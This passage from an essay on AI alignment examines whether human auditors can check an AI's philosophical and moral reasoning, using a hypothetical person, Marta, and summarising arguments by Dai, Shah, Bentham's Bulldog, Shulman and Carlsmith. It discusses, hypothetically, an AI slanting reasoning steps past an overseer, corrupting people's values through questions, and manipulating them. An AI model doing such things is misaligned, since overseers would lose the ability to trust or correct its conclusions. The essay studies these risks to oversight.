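Step-by-step approval works well against an AI that has to slant every step, but no better than a single endorsement against an AI that needs to slant only one. It would also block most good predictions, because Marta would approve all ten steps of a sound extrapolation only 35 percent of the time.

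Her approvals probably wouldn't be independent either. Each step she approves could make the next seem more natural, so a series of small changes might lead her to a conclusion she would have rejected if asked about it directly. As the simulated Marta learns more, the real one would need more teaching before she could judge the next step. If the AI asked the simulated Marta instead, the approvals would come from its own model of her.

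### Philosophical errors that nobody recognizes

Auditors who noticed every slanted step could still miss a philosophical mistake they shared with the AI. A nurse who gives the wrong dose may soon see her patient get worse, but someone who accepts a bad argument about pigs gets no comparable sign of the mistake.

Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, claims that a good long-term future requires right answers to many hard philosophical questions. Dai considers several ways to get them and thinks something is likely to go wrong with each. People might solve the questions before building advanced AI, or understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program it. An AI might learn such reasoning from humans or simulations of them. People might also stop technological progress for thousands or millions of years while they reflect, or keep AIs under the control of users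 who care about getting philosophy right.

In the comments on the post, he explains why human oversight may not be enough. An AI that is unsure what people want might have to ask them about many things, and the questions could corrupt their values. He wants AI to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones, but that requires an understanding of philosophical reasoning that nobody has. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* adds that philosophers still disagree about what values are. Auditors may therefore disagree about what they are checking. An auditor who believes in moral truths might reject a conclusion as false, while another might ask only whether it was Marta's.

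The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that overseers who worry about their values drifting can tell the AI so. A cautious AI could then hold back questions that might be risky until it had helped people work out which ones were. Dai answered that working this out is itself a philosophical problem, and that people might never undo any corruption in the meantime. Another commenter suggested that a fairly good future might need much less philosophy than an ideal one. Dai agreed that there is a significant chance of this but didn't want to rely on it. His caution makes more sense for the future of humanity than for Marta's diet, which she can change again next year.

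Bentham's Bulldog gives a more optimistic reply in *Can AI do philosophy?*. People can recognize that Derek Parfit's philosophy is very good without being able to write anything like it. Human philosophers could therefore grade AIs and select some that were slightly better than themselves. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would judge the quality of the reasoning and ignore whether they agreed with the answer, unless the answer was so wrong that there must have been a serious mistake.

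This might produce better auditors, but moral ventriloquism is a problem from the start, because graders could select AIs that only sound like good philosophers. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good at philosophy, in which case the process might never converge. He thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

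Bentham's Bulldog thinks a plan by Carl Shulman may be the most promising. Developers would train AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving different weights to intuitions and simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask the philosophical questions of the AIs that did best. For Marta, this could replace some arbitrary weights in a model of reflective equilibrium with tested ones. But as Bentham's Bulldog concedes, the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about others. Even if a preference for simplicity improves forecasts, that gives Marta no reason to give up her attachments for a simpler morality.

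In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith doubts that people must settle the philosophy in advance. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He argues that people need to take the next few steps well but don't need to know the whole path, and that they get philosophical questions wrong all the time without permanent damage. He adds that they don't need sophisticated philosophy to recognize the most dangerous things an AI might do, such as killing people or lying about its motives.

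He is also unsure that there is one correct way to extend moral concepts to difficult cases, such as whether people may use pigs for medical experiments. Someone may still want an AI to extend her concepts in her own way, even if she can't describe it. If so, an expert could confirm that an argument about pigs was sound without being able to tell whether it was the one Marta would have followed. Her own verdict would still be part of the evidence, even though an AI might easily sway it.

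Carlsmith thinks manipulation is an exception because people can't leave it for later. Most of the advanced AIs that people work with, including those that help with safety research, may be able to manipulate them. Such an AI would need to apply the concept of manipulation as people would want, even in situations people can't understand. Auditors would face this problem from the start, because a century of simulated reflection would be too long for anyone to read and they would need an AI to summarize it.
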